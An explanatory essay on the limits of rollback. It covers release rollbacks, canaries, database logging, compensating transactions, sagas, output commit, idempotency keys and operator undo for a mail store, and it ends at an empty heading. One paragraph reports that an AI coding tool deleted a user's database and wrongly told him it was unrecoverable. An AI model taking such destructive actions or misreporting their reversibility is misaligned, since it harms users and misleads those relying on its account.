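# What rollback cannot undo: external side effects and persistent state

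## What a rollback reverts and what it leaves in place

A software rollback restores an earlier version of a program, its configuration or a machine-learning model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training), usually because the newer version has a fault. The restored version handles new requests, but the rollback doesn't undo what the faulty version did while handling earlier ones.

A rollback leaves two kinds of things in place. Persistent state is data that remains after the version that wrote it is replaced, such as database records and files. An external side effect is a change outside the state that the operator controls, such as an email in a customer's inbox or a payment that a bank has settled. The operator can still access its own records after a rollback, but not an email that is already on someone else's machine.

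### Why reverting a version is quick

A release is a particular version of a program in use, together with its settings. The Twelve-Factor App's *Build, release, run*, a guide for web developers, requires that every release have its own identifier and that developers only add to the list of releases. Capistrano, a tool for installing software on servers, similarly keeps each release in its own folder, with a link that points to the current one. It rolls back by moving the link, which is fast because nobody has to write or rebuild anything.

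Other tools achieve the same result differently. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many machines, keeps old revisions, so an operator can restore one with a single command. The command restores only the part of the configuration that describes the program itself. If an operator also changed the number of running copies, that number stays as it is. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how the company ships changes, describes blue/green deployment, a more expensive arrangement in which an operator runs two complete copies of a system and sends traffic to one of them. To roll back, the operator switches the traffic to the other copy.

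Rolling back a release can leave some of its effects in place, as an example in *Redeploy and roll back a deployment with CodeDeploy* shows. CodeDeploy is a tool from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, for putting new versions on servers. In the example, a release installs two text files and two scripts, and the scripts create two more text files when they run. On a rollback, CodeDeploy removes the four files on its list of what it installed, then installs the older release. The two files that the scripts created stay on the server because they aren't on the list. CodeDeploy doesn't try to reverse anything else a script did either, so if a script had charged a credit card, the charge would remain.

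The alternative to rolling back is rolling forward, which means repairing the bad release by shipping another change. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, advised against this for most faults that users can see. A developer writing a fix under pressure is likely to make mistakes, and Hilton, a reliability engineer at Google, had seen hurried fixes fail or make matters worse. Google's teams therefore roll back first and investigate afterwards. Hilton says this advice depends on the rollback being easy and low-risk. A rollback is neither when the new version has changed something the old one relies on, for instance by adding a column to a database, because the old version then runs against a layout it was never tested with.

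Some faults appear only under real use, so engineers often give a new version to a small share of users or machines first. This is called a canary release, after the caged birds that miners took underground because gas overcame the birds sooner than the miners. Google defines the practice as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and using the results to decide whether to continue. For example, operators might send 5% of traffic to the new version, compare its error rate with that of the other 95%, and then extend or withdraw the release. The practice is common among companies that can afford the tooling. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, reports that more than 80% of service releases go through a canary at CloudKitchens, which rents out kitchens for food delivery, though that is the company's own count.

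Testing before release cannot fully make up for the limits of rollback. For example, Google warns that artificial test traffic sent to a billing system could trigger calls to credit card companies and result in real charges. Engineers can leave the dangerous paths out of the test, but they then learn less about the code whose mistakes have effects outside the company.

### An invented example: the billing release

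Suppose a company with 2 million users releases a new version of its billing software to 1% of them, 20,000 people, as a canary. The new version miscalculates prices, emails each of these people a wrong invoice, and saves their account record in a new format that the old code cannot read. By the time the staff notice and roll back, 3,000 people have paid.

The rollback restores the old version of the software exactly, so no more wrong invoices go out and the other 1,980,000 users never encounter the fault. On its own, the rollback fixes nothing else, and in one case it does harm.

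The rollback itself cuts 20,000 people off from their accounts, because the new version could read their account records and the old version cannot. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes a similar change, in which the new version starts compressing data before saving it to disk. Once it has written some compressed data, the old version cannot decompress it, and rolling back is no longer an option. Amazon's engineers call such changes "one-way doors" and try to avoid them. The invented company could have avoided this one by first shipping a version that reads both formats and still writes the old one. Because it did not, its engineers have to write a program that translates the 20,000 records back. If the new format kept everything that the old one held, the translation restores the records exactly. If the new format rounded the amounts or dropped a field, the missing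 detail is lost unless a backup has it.

The company can cancel the 20,000 wrong debts in its own books, but it cannot remove the invoice emails from people's inboxes. It can send a correction, which is a compensating action, meaning a new action that makes amends for an earlier one without erasing it. Some of the 17,000 people who have not yet paid will miss the correction and pay the wrong invoice next week, days after the rollback. The number who have paid will therefore rise above 3,000 even though the release is no longer running.

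The company can refund the payments, and for most of the 3,000 customers that will be enough, although they were without the money for some days. If a payment emptied someone's account and the bank charged a fee, the refund does not cover the fee, but the company can pay that too once it hears about it. If a customer missed the rent because of the payment and lost their flat, neither a refund nor an apology puts that right. The company also can't do much about customers who now distrust its invoices. It may never learn about the lost flat or the distrust.

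### Three conditions for exact restoration

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a November preprint about AI agents (AI systems that act through tools), sets three requirements for exact restoration. None is specific to AI, and together they sort the billing case fairly cleanly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy taken before the change. The actor must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone else's intervention. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

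The account records meet all of these conditions, provided that the translation loses nothing and no partner company fetched the records in the meantime. The invoices do not, because outsiders have received them. The company may have a perfect record of who paid what and when, but it still cannot reverse the payments by rollback, because it cannot rewrite its customers' bank balances and the customers have already acted. Waghmare and Sufi make the same point about audit logs, which can supply the full record but nothing else.

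How strictly to read the rule about outsiders is less clear. Read literally, it would make almost everything a public service does irreversible, because even one visitor's ten-second glimpse of a wrong price on a web page can't be exactly undone. Waghmare and Sufi deal with part of this by convention. If a change merely sends out a notification along the way, they judge it by whether the change itself is recoverable. If its purpose was to deliver content to outsiders, they count it as irreversible even if someone can delete the stored message. That seems a sensible place to draw the line, but two careful people could draw it differently.

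Restoring the exact earlier state may be the wrong goal. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, a program edited a file and a later writer changed a different paragraph. Putting back the saved copy of the whole file erased the later writer's work in all four test files. A merge that removed only the program's edit kept the later change. The invented company faces the same choice with its account records. Restoring last night's backup would make every record readable again, but it would also undo any address changes customers have made since. Translating the records one by one is slower but keeps the new addresses.

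### Irreversible for whom, at what cost, and until when

All three requirements refer to a particular actor, so one actor may easily repair an event that another cannot. If a failed release deletes files that an operator wanted to keep, the automatic rollback in AWS's CodeDeploy cannot restore them because the tool has no copy, but an engineer who has one can add the files again. In the billing example, a customer who has paid must ask the company or the bank for the money, while the company can return it unprompted. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, a firm that sells data-recovery software, said more generally in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that bank transfers and actions beyond one's own control are harder to undo.

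An actor can also be wrong about what it can undo. In July 2025, an AI coding tool from Replit deleted a database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin and told him that nobody could restore it. Replit told IT Brew that it had restored the database from a saved checkpoint. Whether damage can be undone depends on the available tools as well as the damage itself, so a claim that it is irreversible needs checking.

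Cost matters because compensation that nobody can afford does not happen. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as compensable only if a known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent state at a "bounded, knowable cost". If each wrong invoice took a five-minute phone call to correct, 20,000 invoices would take about 1,667 hours. A large company would reluctantly pay for that work. A firm with five employees would need all of them to work on nothing else for two months, so it would probably just write to the recipients and hope that was enough.

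The ability to undo a change can also expire. The company can easily withdraw an invoice until the customer pays it, but after that it owes a refund. If it keeps backups for thirty days and somebody discovers the dropped field on the thirty-first, it can no longer restore records that it could have restored the day before. Even the quick part of a rollback can have a time limit, because Kubernetes lets operators limit how many old revisions it keeps, and they can't restore a deleted revision with a single command. An action is therefore irreversible for a given actor, with given means and at a given time, when that actor can neither restore the earlier state nor acceptably compensate for the change.

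### Counting what escapes before the rollback

In the simplest case, the number of effects that a bad release lets out before someone reverses it is a product of four numbers:

escaped effects = requests per second × canary share × effects per request × seconds until reversal

Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests per second, 1% of them go to the canary, and the canary sends a wrong email on one request in five. The canary then handles 10 requests and sends two wrong emails every second. If the rollback takes effect after ten minutes, the canary will have sent 1,200 wrong emails, whereas a release to everyone would have sent 120,000. At two per second, the hypothetical billing release would have needed almost three hours to send its 20,000 invoices. Google reasons the same way about failed requests. A fault that breaks 20% of requests in a canary with 5% of traffic breaks 1% of requests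 overall.

The damage from a faulty canary depends as much on how long it runs as on its share of traffic. Google's comparison assumes that detecting a fault and rolling back take about as long with a canary as without one. This favors small canaries, whose faults can take longer to detect because they produce less evidence per minute. Their errors can also be hard to spot in service-wide monitoring, where an error rate of 1% may look normal. Google's solution is to monitor each version separately, which works for failed requests. But a server that emails a wrong invoice still reports success, so the fault may go unnoticed until a customer complains. If that takes a day, a 1% canary will have sent 172,800 wrong emails, more than a full release would send in the ten minutes before a rollback.

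The formula also assumes that traffic is steady and that harm grows in proportion to it. According to Google's *Testing for Reliability*, most bugs do behave that way, but some damage stored data at random, and a later user's request then runs into the damage. That user may well be on the old version, since a canary often shares a database with the rest of the service. These bugs can therefore affect people outside the canary, and can continue to do so after the rollback.

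Where the formula does hold, a canary release limits the number of effects but doesn't make any of them reversible. Using a 1% canary instead of a full release turns 120,000 wrong emails into 1,200, none of which can be unsent. For emails, that reduction solves most of the problem, because the company can send 1,200 corrections in a morning. It helps much less when a single effect does all the harm. Google notes that its arithmetic is about availability and leaves out incidents such as a data leak. A request that sends a customer list to a stranger counts as only one effect. The canary makes that request about a hundred times less likely in any given minute, but it doesn't help the company get the list back.

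## Databases, 1978 to 1990: actions that cannot be undone and how to compensate for them

Database researchers built systems that could restore an earlier state exactly by making all three necessary conditions hold for a second or two at a time. They also had to work out what to do after that.

### How a database undoes half a transfer

A transaction is a group of changes that a database treats as one. In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), Jim Gray, who had worked on the problem at IBM, took the idea from contract law, where the parties negotiate for as long as they like and a signature then binds them all at once. Gray required three things of a transaction: it must leave the records in a state that obeys the rules (for example, moving money must not create any), it must happen completely or not at all, and no later failure can remove it once it has happened. A transaction becomes binding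 when it commits. If it stops before then, it aborts, and the database has to undo any changes it had already made.

If account A holds $500 and account B holds $200, a program that transfers $100 from A to B must lower A to $400 and raise B to $300. If the machine crashes between the two updates, A holds $400, B still holds $200, and the bank's books are $100 short.

System R, an experimental IBM database from the 1970s, repaired such cases with a log, a running list of changes kept on disk. Gray, McJones and colleagues, in *The Recovery Manager of the System R Database Manager*, described the method in 1981. Its programmers wrote every kind of change as a set of three operations:

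- DO makes the change and writes a log record with enough detail to reverse or repeat it.
- UNDO reads that record and puts the old value back.
- REDO reads the same record and puts the new value in place.

The log record for the first half of the transfer names the transaction and account A and gives the old value, 500, and the new one, 400. The scheme depends on two timing rules. First, the log record must reach the disk before the changed account does, because otherwise a crash could leave a balance of $400 on disk and no trace of the $500. Lindsay (2008), in *Jim Gray at IBM*, traces this rule, known as write-ahead logging, to notes that Gray published in 1978. Second, the transaction commits when a final "commit" record appears in the log on disk.

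When the machine restarts after the crash, the database finds records for the transfer but no commit record. It reads them backward, undoing each change, and A returns to $500. If the crash had come just after the commit record was written but before the new balances were on disk, the database would have used REDO to set A to $400 and B to $300. Either way, the two accounts add up to $700.

Database systems routinely undid transactions. Gray and colleagues estimated that about 97% of transactions succeeded, and that almost all the others failed because a user typed something wrong or cancelled. A system running one transaction per second therefore had to undo one about twice a minute. Keeping the log typically added less than 5% to the number of instructions executed. The undo command in a word processor uses a relative of this log. In *A Conversation with Jim Gray* (Dr. Dobb's), Gray said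 that his group drew largely on Interlisp, a programming system that let people undo their previous statements.

System R also locked each record that a transaction changed, so that no other program could read the $400 until the transfer committed or the database undid it. System R released the locks at commit, and from then on the bank could change the result only by running another transaction.

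Database engineers also use "rollback" to mean undoing an unfinished transaction. Unlike the rollback of a software release, this reverts data rather than code, and it only works before the transaction commits. It would not have helped the 20,000 people in the billing example. Their wrong invoices came from transactions that had committed normally, because a wrong price breaks no rule that the database checks.

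### Actions that have to wait for the commit

Gray divided the actions in a transaction into three kinds. An unprotected action, such as writing to a temporary file, needs no undoing because the file's contents don't matter afterwards. A protected action, such as an ordinary change to a database record, can be undone and must be if the transaction aborts. A real action cannot be undone. Gray illustrated the difference with Theseus, whose ball of string led him back out of the Labyrinth but could not revive the Minotaur. His examples of real actions are operating cash dispensers and airplane wings, and he also counted the commit itself as one.

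Since a database can't undo a real action, Gray's rule is to hold it back until the transaction commits. Suppose a customer asks a cash machine for $100. The program records the withdrawal and asks for the cash, but the database only adds the request to a list of deferred operations. If the transaction aborts, the database discards the list and the cash stays in the machine. If it commits, the database carries out each operation on the list. If a crash interrupts this, the database starts the list again after the restart, so each operation carries a number that lets the system recognise and skip any it has already done. Researchers working on networks of computers later called a closely related rule for messages "output commit".

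The first version of System R did not follow the rule for messages. Programs sent messages to the user's screen through the operating system, so the log did not cover them. In the System R paper's example program, the line that reports a successful transfer comes just before the commit. A crash between the two could undo the transfer after a bank clerk had read that it was done. Gray and colleagues called the omission "a major design error" and noted that commercial systems already handled messages properly.

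Deferral helps when a transaction fails before it commits, but not when it commits with the wrong contents, as happened with the wrong invoices.

The rule has a drawback even when the contents are right. A program that waits for the commit before it opens the cash drawer can't make the commit depend on whether the drawer opens. If the drawer jams, the customer's account is $100 lower and the customer has no cash. The bank then has to put the money back with a second transaction.

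### Compensating for a missile

Gray called such a second transaction a compensating transaction. For example, if a company has underpaid someone, it runs another transaction that pays the rest. He pointed out that accountants had worked this way for centuries. They mark an error in the books and add a new entry that corrects it, never altering the original.

Lindsay, who worked on System R with Gray, gives a less comfortable example. If the transaction has fired a missile, he jokes, the compensation could be "debit quantity on hand and send apologies". The debit makes the inventory record correct again, and a database can guarantee it, but the sender has no control over whether the people the missile hit accept the apology.

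Less drastic actions have the same problem. Gray told Dr. Dobb's that after handing someone a dollar bill, he could only ask for it back. That request is a new action, and the other person can refuse it.

Even a compensation that everyone accepts leaves a trace. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a 2011 survey by Colombo and Pace that traces the idea of compensation to a 1973 paper by Davies, uses this to distinguish compensating for a transaction from undoing it. Undoing a transaction removes the evidence of both the action and its reversal, while a compensation leaves both visible. If a bank returns a mistaken transfer in full, the account still shows both payments. The bank may also charge a fee for the correction, which changes the balance.

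### Sagas: compensation for a long task

Locks suit short transactions. When Gray wrote, the largest banks and airlines had about 10,000 terminals but only about 100 transactions running at any instant, each lasting a second or two. If a trip that takes a travel agent three days to arrange were one transaction, it would lock airline seats and hotel rooms for three days. The agent also couldn't abort it alone, because each booking is a completed deal with another company.

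Gray proposed that the log of the larger task should record, for each completed booking, the name of the transaction that would compensate for it and the details that transaction needs. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) developed and named a scheme of this kind in *SAGAS*. A saga is a long task that a designer has split into a sequence of ordinary transactions, T1 to Tn, between which other transactions can run. The database guarantees that either every step completes or it runs compensating transactions for the steps that did.

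The designer pairs each step with its compensation, so T1 has C1, T2 has C2, and so on up to Cn. The system then runs the saga as follows:

1. It runs T1, which commits at once and releases its locks. It does the same with T2 and each later step.
2. If every step succeeds, the saga is complete and the order of execution was T1, T2, …, Tn.
3. If step Tj+1 fails, the database undoes that step from the log, exactly, because it never committed.
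4. The system then compensates for the finished steps, starting with the latest. The full order of execution is T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1.

The compensations run in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. If T1 opens a customer's account and T2 deposits money into it, closing the account first would leave C2 with no account to withdraw the money from. System R reads its log backward for the same reason.

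Cn never runs in this scheme, since no step after Tn can fail. The designer needs it only if the customer may cancel the whole saga later. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), who defined sagas formally in *ACTA*, stress that the steps can commit before the saga does. These early commits free the locks, but they also cause most of the trouble with sagas.

### A trip with one imperfect compensation

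Suppose an agency books a trip in three steps. T1 buys a flight for $400, T2 pays a hotel $300 and T3 reserves a car. The hotel refunds cancelled bookings in full, but the airline keeps $60.

The flight and hotel bookings succeed, but T3 fails because no cars are left. T3 changed nothing, so it needs no compensation. C2 cancels the hotel and refunds $300, then C1 cancels the flight and refunds $340. Both compensations run as designed, but the customer has no trip and has lost $60 of the $700 paid.

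The scheme does not specify whether a $60 loss is acceptable. The agency could write C1 so that it also pays the customer $60 from the agency's own account, which would refund the customer in full and leave the agency with the loss.

A cheaper remedy is to change the order of the bookings. If the agency books the hotel first, then the car, and buys the flight last, a missing car costs nobody anything, and neither does a full plane if the car firm also lets customers cancel for free. If one trip in twenty fails because no car is available, the original order costs $60 on 50 of every 1,000 trips, or $3,000, and the new order costs nothing. This again applies Gray's rule about real actions, here to a step that is only partly reversible.

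Only one step can go last, though. If the customer also wants a nonrefundable concert ticket, the agency must buy either the ticket or the flight first and risk losing money if the other sells out. It can avoid the risk only if one of the sellers agrees to hold a seat before taking payment.

### When others have already acted on the change

Databases hide a transaction's unfinished work because other transactions may act on it. Colombo and Pace describe two transfers that run at the same time. The first moves €100 into account A, and the second moves €90 from A to account B. If A was nearly empty, the second transfer is possible only because of the first. If the database undoes the first, it has to undo the second too, then any transaction that used the €90 in B, and so on.

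When a transaction aborts, the database may also have to abort transactions that read its uncommitted changes. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, call this a cascading abort and warn that the number of transactions involved can grow beyond control. The chain may also reach a transaction that has already committed, which by definition the database cannot abort. Most databases avoid the problem by preventing transactions from reading each other's uncommitted changes.

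Sagas deliberately give up that protection. The protection also doesn't help with a transaction that was "committed erroneously", meaning that the system found nothing wrong at the time and people later discovered a reason to reverse it. This is the usual situation after a bad release.

Korth, Levy and Silberschatz propose to stop the chain at its first link. The compensation for a transaction T cancels what T did but leaves alone the work of the transactions that read T's results. It has to bring the database to a state that obeys its rules, though not necessarily to the state that would exist if T had never run. They add some requirements:

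- Where no other transaction has read or built on T's changes, compensating for T must amount to plain undoing.
- Other transactions must see the data either before the compensation or after it, never partway through.
- If the later transactions made some condition true, and removing T doesn't itself break that condition, the compensation must keep it true.
- A compensation that has started must finish. If a crash interrupts it, the system resumes it after the restart instead of undoing it.

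In their airline example, they accept a final state that differs from the one that would have existed without transaction T. A flight has 100 seats, 95 of them reserved, and a counter shows that the airline has rejected 10 requests. T reserves the last five seats. Another customer asks for three and is refused, which raises the counter to 11. T's customer then cancels, and the compensation subtracts five from the reserved seats but leaves the counter at 11. Without T, the other customer would have got the three seats and the counter would have stayed at 10.

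| | Seats reserved | Requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95 | 10 |
| After T reserves five | 100 | 10 |
| After the request for three | 100 | 11 |
| After the compensation | 95 | 11 |
| If T had never run | 98 | 10 |

In the final records, the flight isn't overbooked and the counter is accurate, but the result differs from what it would have been without T, because a customer who would have had three seats has none. The paper describes this outcome as intuitively acceptable, and for an airline it probably is. It may not be acceptable to the customer who was turned away, especially if the next flight was also full. The paper mentions a more generous compensation that could help by giving the freed seats to people on the waiting list.

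The paper also works out when a compensation leaves no such difference. Roughly, the later transactions and the compensation must give the same result in either order. If T adds $100 to an account, someone else adds $30, and the compensation subtracts $100, the account ends up $30 higher, just as it would have without T. If the compensation had instead copied the old balance back from the log, it would have erased the $30. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a saved copy erased a later writer's paragraph in the same way.

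Compensation is harder when other programs make decisions based on a transaction's results. If the bank approves a loan because an account holds over $1,000, and it holds that much only because T added $100, subtracting the $100 later doesn't withdraw the loan. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz admit that many practical transactions don't meet their conditions, and they suggest showing early results only to those that do and making the rest wait. For simplicity, they also leave out real actions, such as dispensing money or firing a missile, so their theory covers the stock count in Lindsay's example but not the apology.

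### Where sagas can fail

Other transactions can see a saga's unfinished work while it runs, and the refused airline customer is a mild example of the consequences. During a three-day booking, a hotel may turn away several guests because it is holding a room that it releases on the third day. The saga's compensating steps do nothing for those guests, because the agency's log records only the agency's own steps.

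Someone also has to work out a compensation for every step in advance. Gray didn't expect this to be much of a burden, because most applications already had a transaction to reverse each of their others. That was a fair assumption for airlines and banks, which were cancelling bookings and refunding payments long before they had computers. It is less true of sending an email, for which the best compensation is usually a follow-up email.

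The compensation must also be correct, and mistakes in it can go unnoticed for a long time. System R's UNDO operations ran about twice a minute on a busy system, so a fault in one had many chances to appear. A saga's compensation runs only when a later step fails, which might happen twice a year. It may also contain the same fault that made it necessary. If a billing program charges $110 for a $100 service, and its refund step looks up the price instead of the amount paid, the customer gets only $100 back.

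Rolling back the software can remove the code needed to compensate for unfinished work. Suppose a new version of the booking program adds a step that buys travel insurance and a compensation that cancels it. If the company returns to the old version while some bookings are half finished, the old code cannot cancel any insurance already bought for them. The engineers would have to finish or compensate for those bookings before they roll back, or write a program to do it afterwards.

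Finally, a compensation can fail. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz require it to finish once it has started, and a database can guarantee that for its own records by trying again after every crash. The agency can't guarantee it for a hotel. If the hotel's computer is down, the agency can retry the cancellation in an hour, but if the hotel has gone bankrupt, retrying will not recover the $300. Some later formal models of sagas treat a failed compensation as a catastrophe that ends the whole process. Gray suggested that in such cases the compensating transaction should send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". He conceded that this might not seem very satisfying, but thought it better than the entirely manual process common at the time, since the person would at least have a record of what had been done and what still needed undoing.

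## Networked systems, 1985 to 2003: messages already sent and undo for system operators

Under Gray's rule for real actions, a cash machine dispenses money only after one database has a commit record on disk. When a task runs across several computers, there is no single record to wait for. Any of them can crash on its own, and by then the others may have acted on its messages.

### Messages from a lost state

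Programs that run for hours or days often save checkpoints, which are copies of their state. After a crash, such a program restarts from its latest checkpoint and repeats the work it had done since. Messages complicate this, as Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002) explain in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*. Suppose one program sends another a message, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint it saved before sending. The second program has now received a message that the first has no record of sending. The first program may not send it again, because repeated work can turn out differently if, for example, other messages arrive in a new order. The second program therefore has to return to a checkpoint it saved before receiving the message, which may force a third program back too. In the worst case, this domino effect returns every program to its starting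 point, and the system loses all its work.

Although this is inefficient, it leaves the programs in agreement, because each of them can return to an earlier state. The survey uses "outside world" for anything that cannot be rolled back, such as a printer that has printed a character or a cash machine that has paid out. The output commit problem is deciding when a system may send a message to the outside world. Usually, it may do so only once the state that produced the message is sure to survive any later failure.

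In 1985, Strom and Yemini, two IBM researchers, published a method called optimistic recovery. Each program logs the messages it receives on disk. The method assumes that a program that starts from the same state and gets the same messages in the same order always does the same thing, so after a crash it can load a checkpoint, replay the logged messages and return to the state it was in before. An outgoing message is safe to release once the logs hold every incoming message it depends on, including those that other machines received.

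Strom and Yemini's patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, illustrates this with two programs and a printer. In a similar case with invented timings, server A takes orders and server B prints receipts. Saving a message to disk takes 8 milliseconds (ms), while sending one between the servers and processing one take 1 ms each. Each server processes a message while still saving it.

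| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | An order reaches A, which starts saving and processing it |
| 1 ms | A sends B a message about the order |
| 2 ms | The message reaches B, which starts saving and processing it |
| 3 ms | B has the receipt ready but holds it back |
| 8 ms | A finishes saving the order and notifies B |
| 9 ms | The notice reaches B |
| 10 ms | B finishes saving A's message and sends the receipt to the printer |

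If A crashes at 5 ms, it restarts without the order, which it had only in memory. B's state depends on the order, so B returns to the point before A's message and discards the receipt. If B had printed the receipt at 3 ms, the customer would have proof of an order that neither server has a record of.

B can work out when to print the receipt because every message carries a list showing, for each server, the latest message it depends on. Each server also keeps a list of how much the others have saved. Once the second list shows that every message in the first has been saved, B can print the receipt.

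### What the delay costs

The finished receipt waits 7 ms in this example. Servers often save messages in batches, though, and if A wrote to disk only once every 100 ms, the wait could be more than ten times as long.

The alternative, pessimistic logging, is to save each message before acting on it. The finished receipt can then print immediately, but every earlier step has to wait for a save. A would save the order until 8 ms and process it by 9 ms. B would receive A's message at 10 ms, save it until 18 ms and print at 19 ms, almost twice as late as in the table. Elnozahy and colleagues nevertheless rate pessimistic logging "fastest" at releasing output and optimistic logging "slow", because their measure starts when the program issues the output and so leaves out the earlier waiting. They rate systems without message logs "very slow" at best, because all the programs involved may have to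 save their whole state before a single message can leave. Every commercial message-logging system they cite uses pessimistic logging, because recovery is simpler.

The boundary between inside and outside the system can move. Strom and Yemini point out that if the receiver is a database that can abort its work, the system can send a message early and follow it with a signal to commit or abort. An abort wastes some of the database's work but requires no compensation. An airline that holds a seat before taking payment gives the travel agency in the earlier example the same benefit, which a printer can't provide.

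Like Gray's deferred operations, output commit protects against crashes but not against incorrect output. If a bug makes B print the wrong price, replay after a crash will reproduce the same wrong price.

### Retries that act twice

A confirmation is an output too, so under Strom and Yemini's method the system holds it back until the order is on disk. If no confirmation arrives, the customer's program has to guess why. Jena and Dalal (2020) explain in *The Idempotency HTTP Header Field*, a proposed web standard, that when a request times out, the sender cannot tell whether the request or the reply was lost. If the request was lost, the sender has to try again for the payment to happen. If only the reply was lost, the server has already made the payment, and trying again may make a second one.

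Programs that share a recovery system can number their messages and skip repeats, as a database does with its deferred operations. A shop's website and a bank usually don't share such numbering.

Some requests are harmless to repeat. Setting a balance to $400 twice has the same effect as doing it once, which makes the operation idempotent. Subtracting $100 is not idempotent, and neither are POST requests, which websites commonly use to create orders and payments. An idempotency key makes them safe to repeat:

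1. The shop's program creates a unique key, saves it, and sends it with a request to pay $100.
2. The bank's server has no record of the key, so it makes the payment and stores the key with the result.
3. The reply gets lost. The shop's program sends the same request again with the same key.
4. The server finds the key and returns the stored result without paying again.

If the first request never arrived, the server has no record of the key at step 4 and makes the payment then. The shop's program can therefore do the same thing in both cases, without determining which one occurred.

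The scheme works only if the shop's program sends the same key when it retries, so the program must save the key before it sends the first request. If it crashes and makes up a new key after restarting, the server treats the retry as a new payment. The same fault has returned with AI agents restored from checkpoints. Each key must also belong to only one request, or the server might answer a request for a second, different payment with the result of the first and never make the second payment. An early draft of the standard, quoted in *Header for idempotency*, a 2021 mailing-list thread, forbids reusing a key with different contents. Infusionsoft, a business-software company, goes further in its design rules and requires different keys for an order and its payment.

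The server also has to remember the key long enough to recognize a late retry. The payment company Payabli keeps keys for one minute, according to its developer guide *Prevent Duplicate Requests*. If a shop's connection fails for ten minutes and its program then retries, the key is gone and the customer may pay twice. The server should also store the key and the payment in one transaction, because a crash between two separate writes could also make the customer pay twice.

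Many companies use idempotency keys, but the standard for them, *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), was still a draft when version 07 was published in October 2025.

### Rewind, repair and replay

In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) addressed a case that output commit does not cover, in which a system keeps running but does the wrong thing. They cite studies that attribute roughly 20% to 50% of outages to operators, the people who run computer systems. Suppose an operator misconfigures a spam filter and it discards good mail for a day. Restoring last night's backup would also lose everything since then, as in the billing example.

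Brown and Patterson, at the University of California, Berkeley, built an email store that could recover that day. It works in three steps:

1. **Rewind.** The operator returns the whole system, including the operating system, to a copy saved before the mistake.
2. **Repair.** The operator changes anything that needs changing, such as the filter's settings.
3. **Replay.** The system carries out the users' actions since then again, on the repaired system.

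The rewind restores all the stored data because a fault may have corrupted it in ways that nobody has identified. The replay can't copy the day's old results forward, because that would overwrite the repair with the damage it was meant to fix. A database replays its log after a crash to reach the same result as before, whereas Brown and Patterson wanted a different result.

They therefore had to record users' requests separately from what the faulty system had done with them. They put a program between the users and the mail server that turned each request into one of 13 kinds of record, which they called verbs. If a user deletes a message, the verb contains the request to delete and the identity of the message, but not which parts of the disk changed. Because the program records each request before the mail server handles it, the log includes even mail that the server wrongly rejects. The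 operator can also replace the mail server's software during the repair, as long as the new software accepts the same requests.

Mail programs normally refer to a message by its position in a folder or by a number that the server may change. If the repaired system lets in two more messages, "delete message 5" may remove the wrong one. Brown and Patterson solved this by adding a permanent label to the header of every message as it arrived.

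The system uses the same code to carry out each verb when the user first makes the request and during a replay, so a bug in that code is likely to show up in ordinary use, unlike a bug in a saga's compensation.

### When the new history contradicts the old one

A replay on a repaired system should produce different results, and most of the differences are improvements. Differences cause trouble when they affect something a user has already seen, so the store keeps a short fingerprint of what it showed each user and compares it with the replay's results. It ignores new messages and changes in message order, and acts only if something the user saw has changed or disappeared, or if a command that worked before now fails.

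The mail store usually puts a message in the user's mailbox with an apology, a list of the changes and an explanation of why they were necessary. If a replayed action needs a folder that no longer exists, the store creates a substitute inside a folder called Lost&Found and redirects later actions on the missing folder there.

A user may also have acted on what they saw. Suppose a faulty upgrade garbles incoming mail, and at 10:00 a user opens an unreadable message and deletes it. At noon the operator rewinds to 9:00, repairs the fault and replays the morning. The message now arrives intact, but the replay also includes her deletion. The system cannot determine whether she would have deleted a readable message, so Brown and Patterson's design cancels the deletion, informs her and lets her decide again. It does this mainly for actions that destroy or overwrite something, since wrongly keeping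 a message does less harm than wrongly deleting it.

The store treats failed requests differently. If a user tries to create a folder with an illegal name, sees an error and picks another name, the replay leaves out the first attempt because the user has already worked around the error. It does so even if the repaired system would accept the original name.

Incoming mail leaves more time for undo, because senders are used to delays. When the store rejects a message, it immediately tells the sender that delivery has failed but that it will keep trying, typically for four hours, and it sends the final rejection only after that. If the operator corrects a wrong setting in that time, the replay delivers the message and the final rejection never goes out. This is output commit with a wait of hours instead of 7 ms, which gives a person time to notice a mistake.

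### What the undo cost in time and storage

Brown and Patterson tested the store for 30 minutes under a simulated load of 10,000 users at their busiest time of day. Recording the verbs lengthened a typical session, from login to logout, by 62 to 484 ms. They considered this acceptable because people start to find a system sluggish at about one second.

The log took up 206.5 MB, but more than half of it was garbage from a programming bug. Without the bug, it would have taken up an estimated 96.2 MB, of which 71% was copies of incoming mail. At that rate, a 120 GB disk could hold about three weeks of history for 10,000 users.

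Rewinding took almost ten minutes on average, but it allowed an operator who had rewound too far to go forward again. The storage system's own restore command took 8 seconds but destroyed all later copies, which would have made this impossible.

Replay was the system's weakest part, running at about 8.8 verbs per second, only 1.3 times the rate at which 10,000 users produced them. Half an hour of peak traffic would take about 23 minutes to replay, and a full day at that load about 18 hours, although a real day has quieter periods. Until the replay finishes, users can read their mail but can't change anything, and new mail waits. An operator who notices a mistake a day late might reasonably prefer to leave the system running and repair the damage by hand. Brown and Patterson blamed most of the slowness on opening and closing a connection for every verb, an overhead that better engineering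 could reduce.

These tests measured the tool's overhead but not how much it helps. Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) then ran a study with human participants and found both benefits and areas where the tool needed improvement.

### What the store could explain but not reverse

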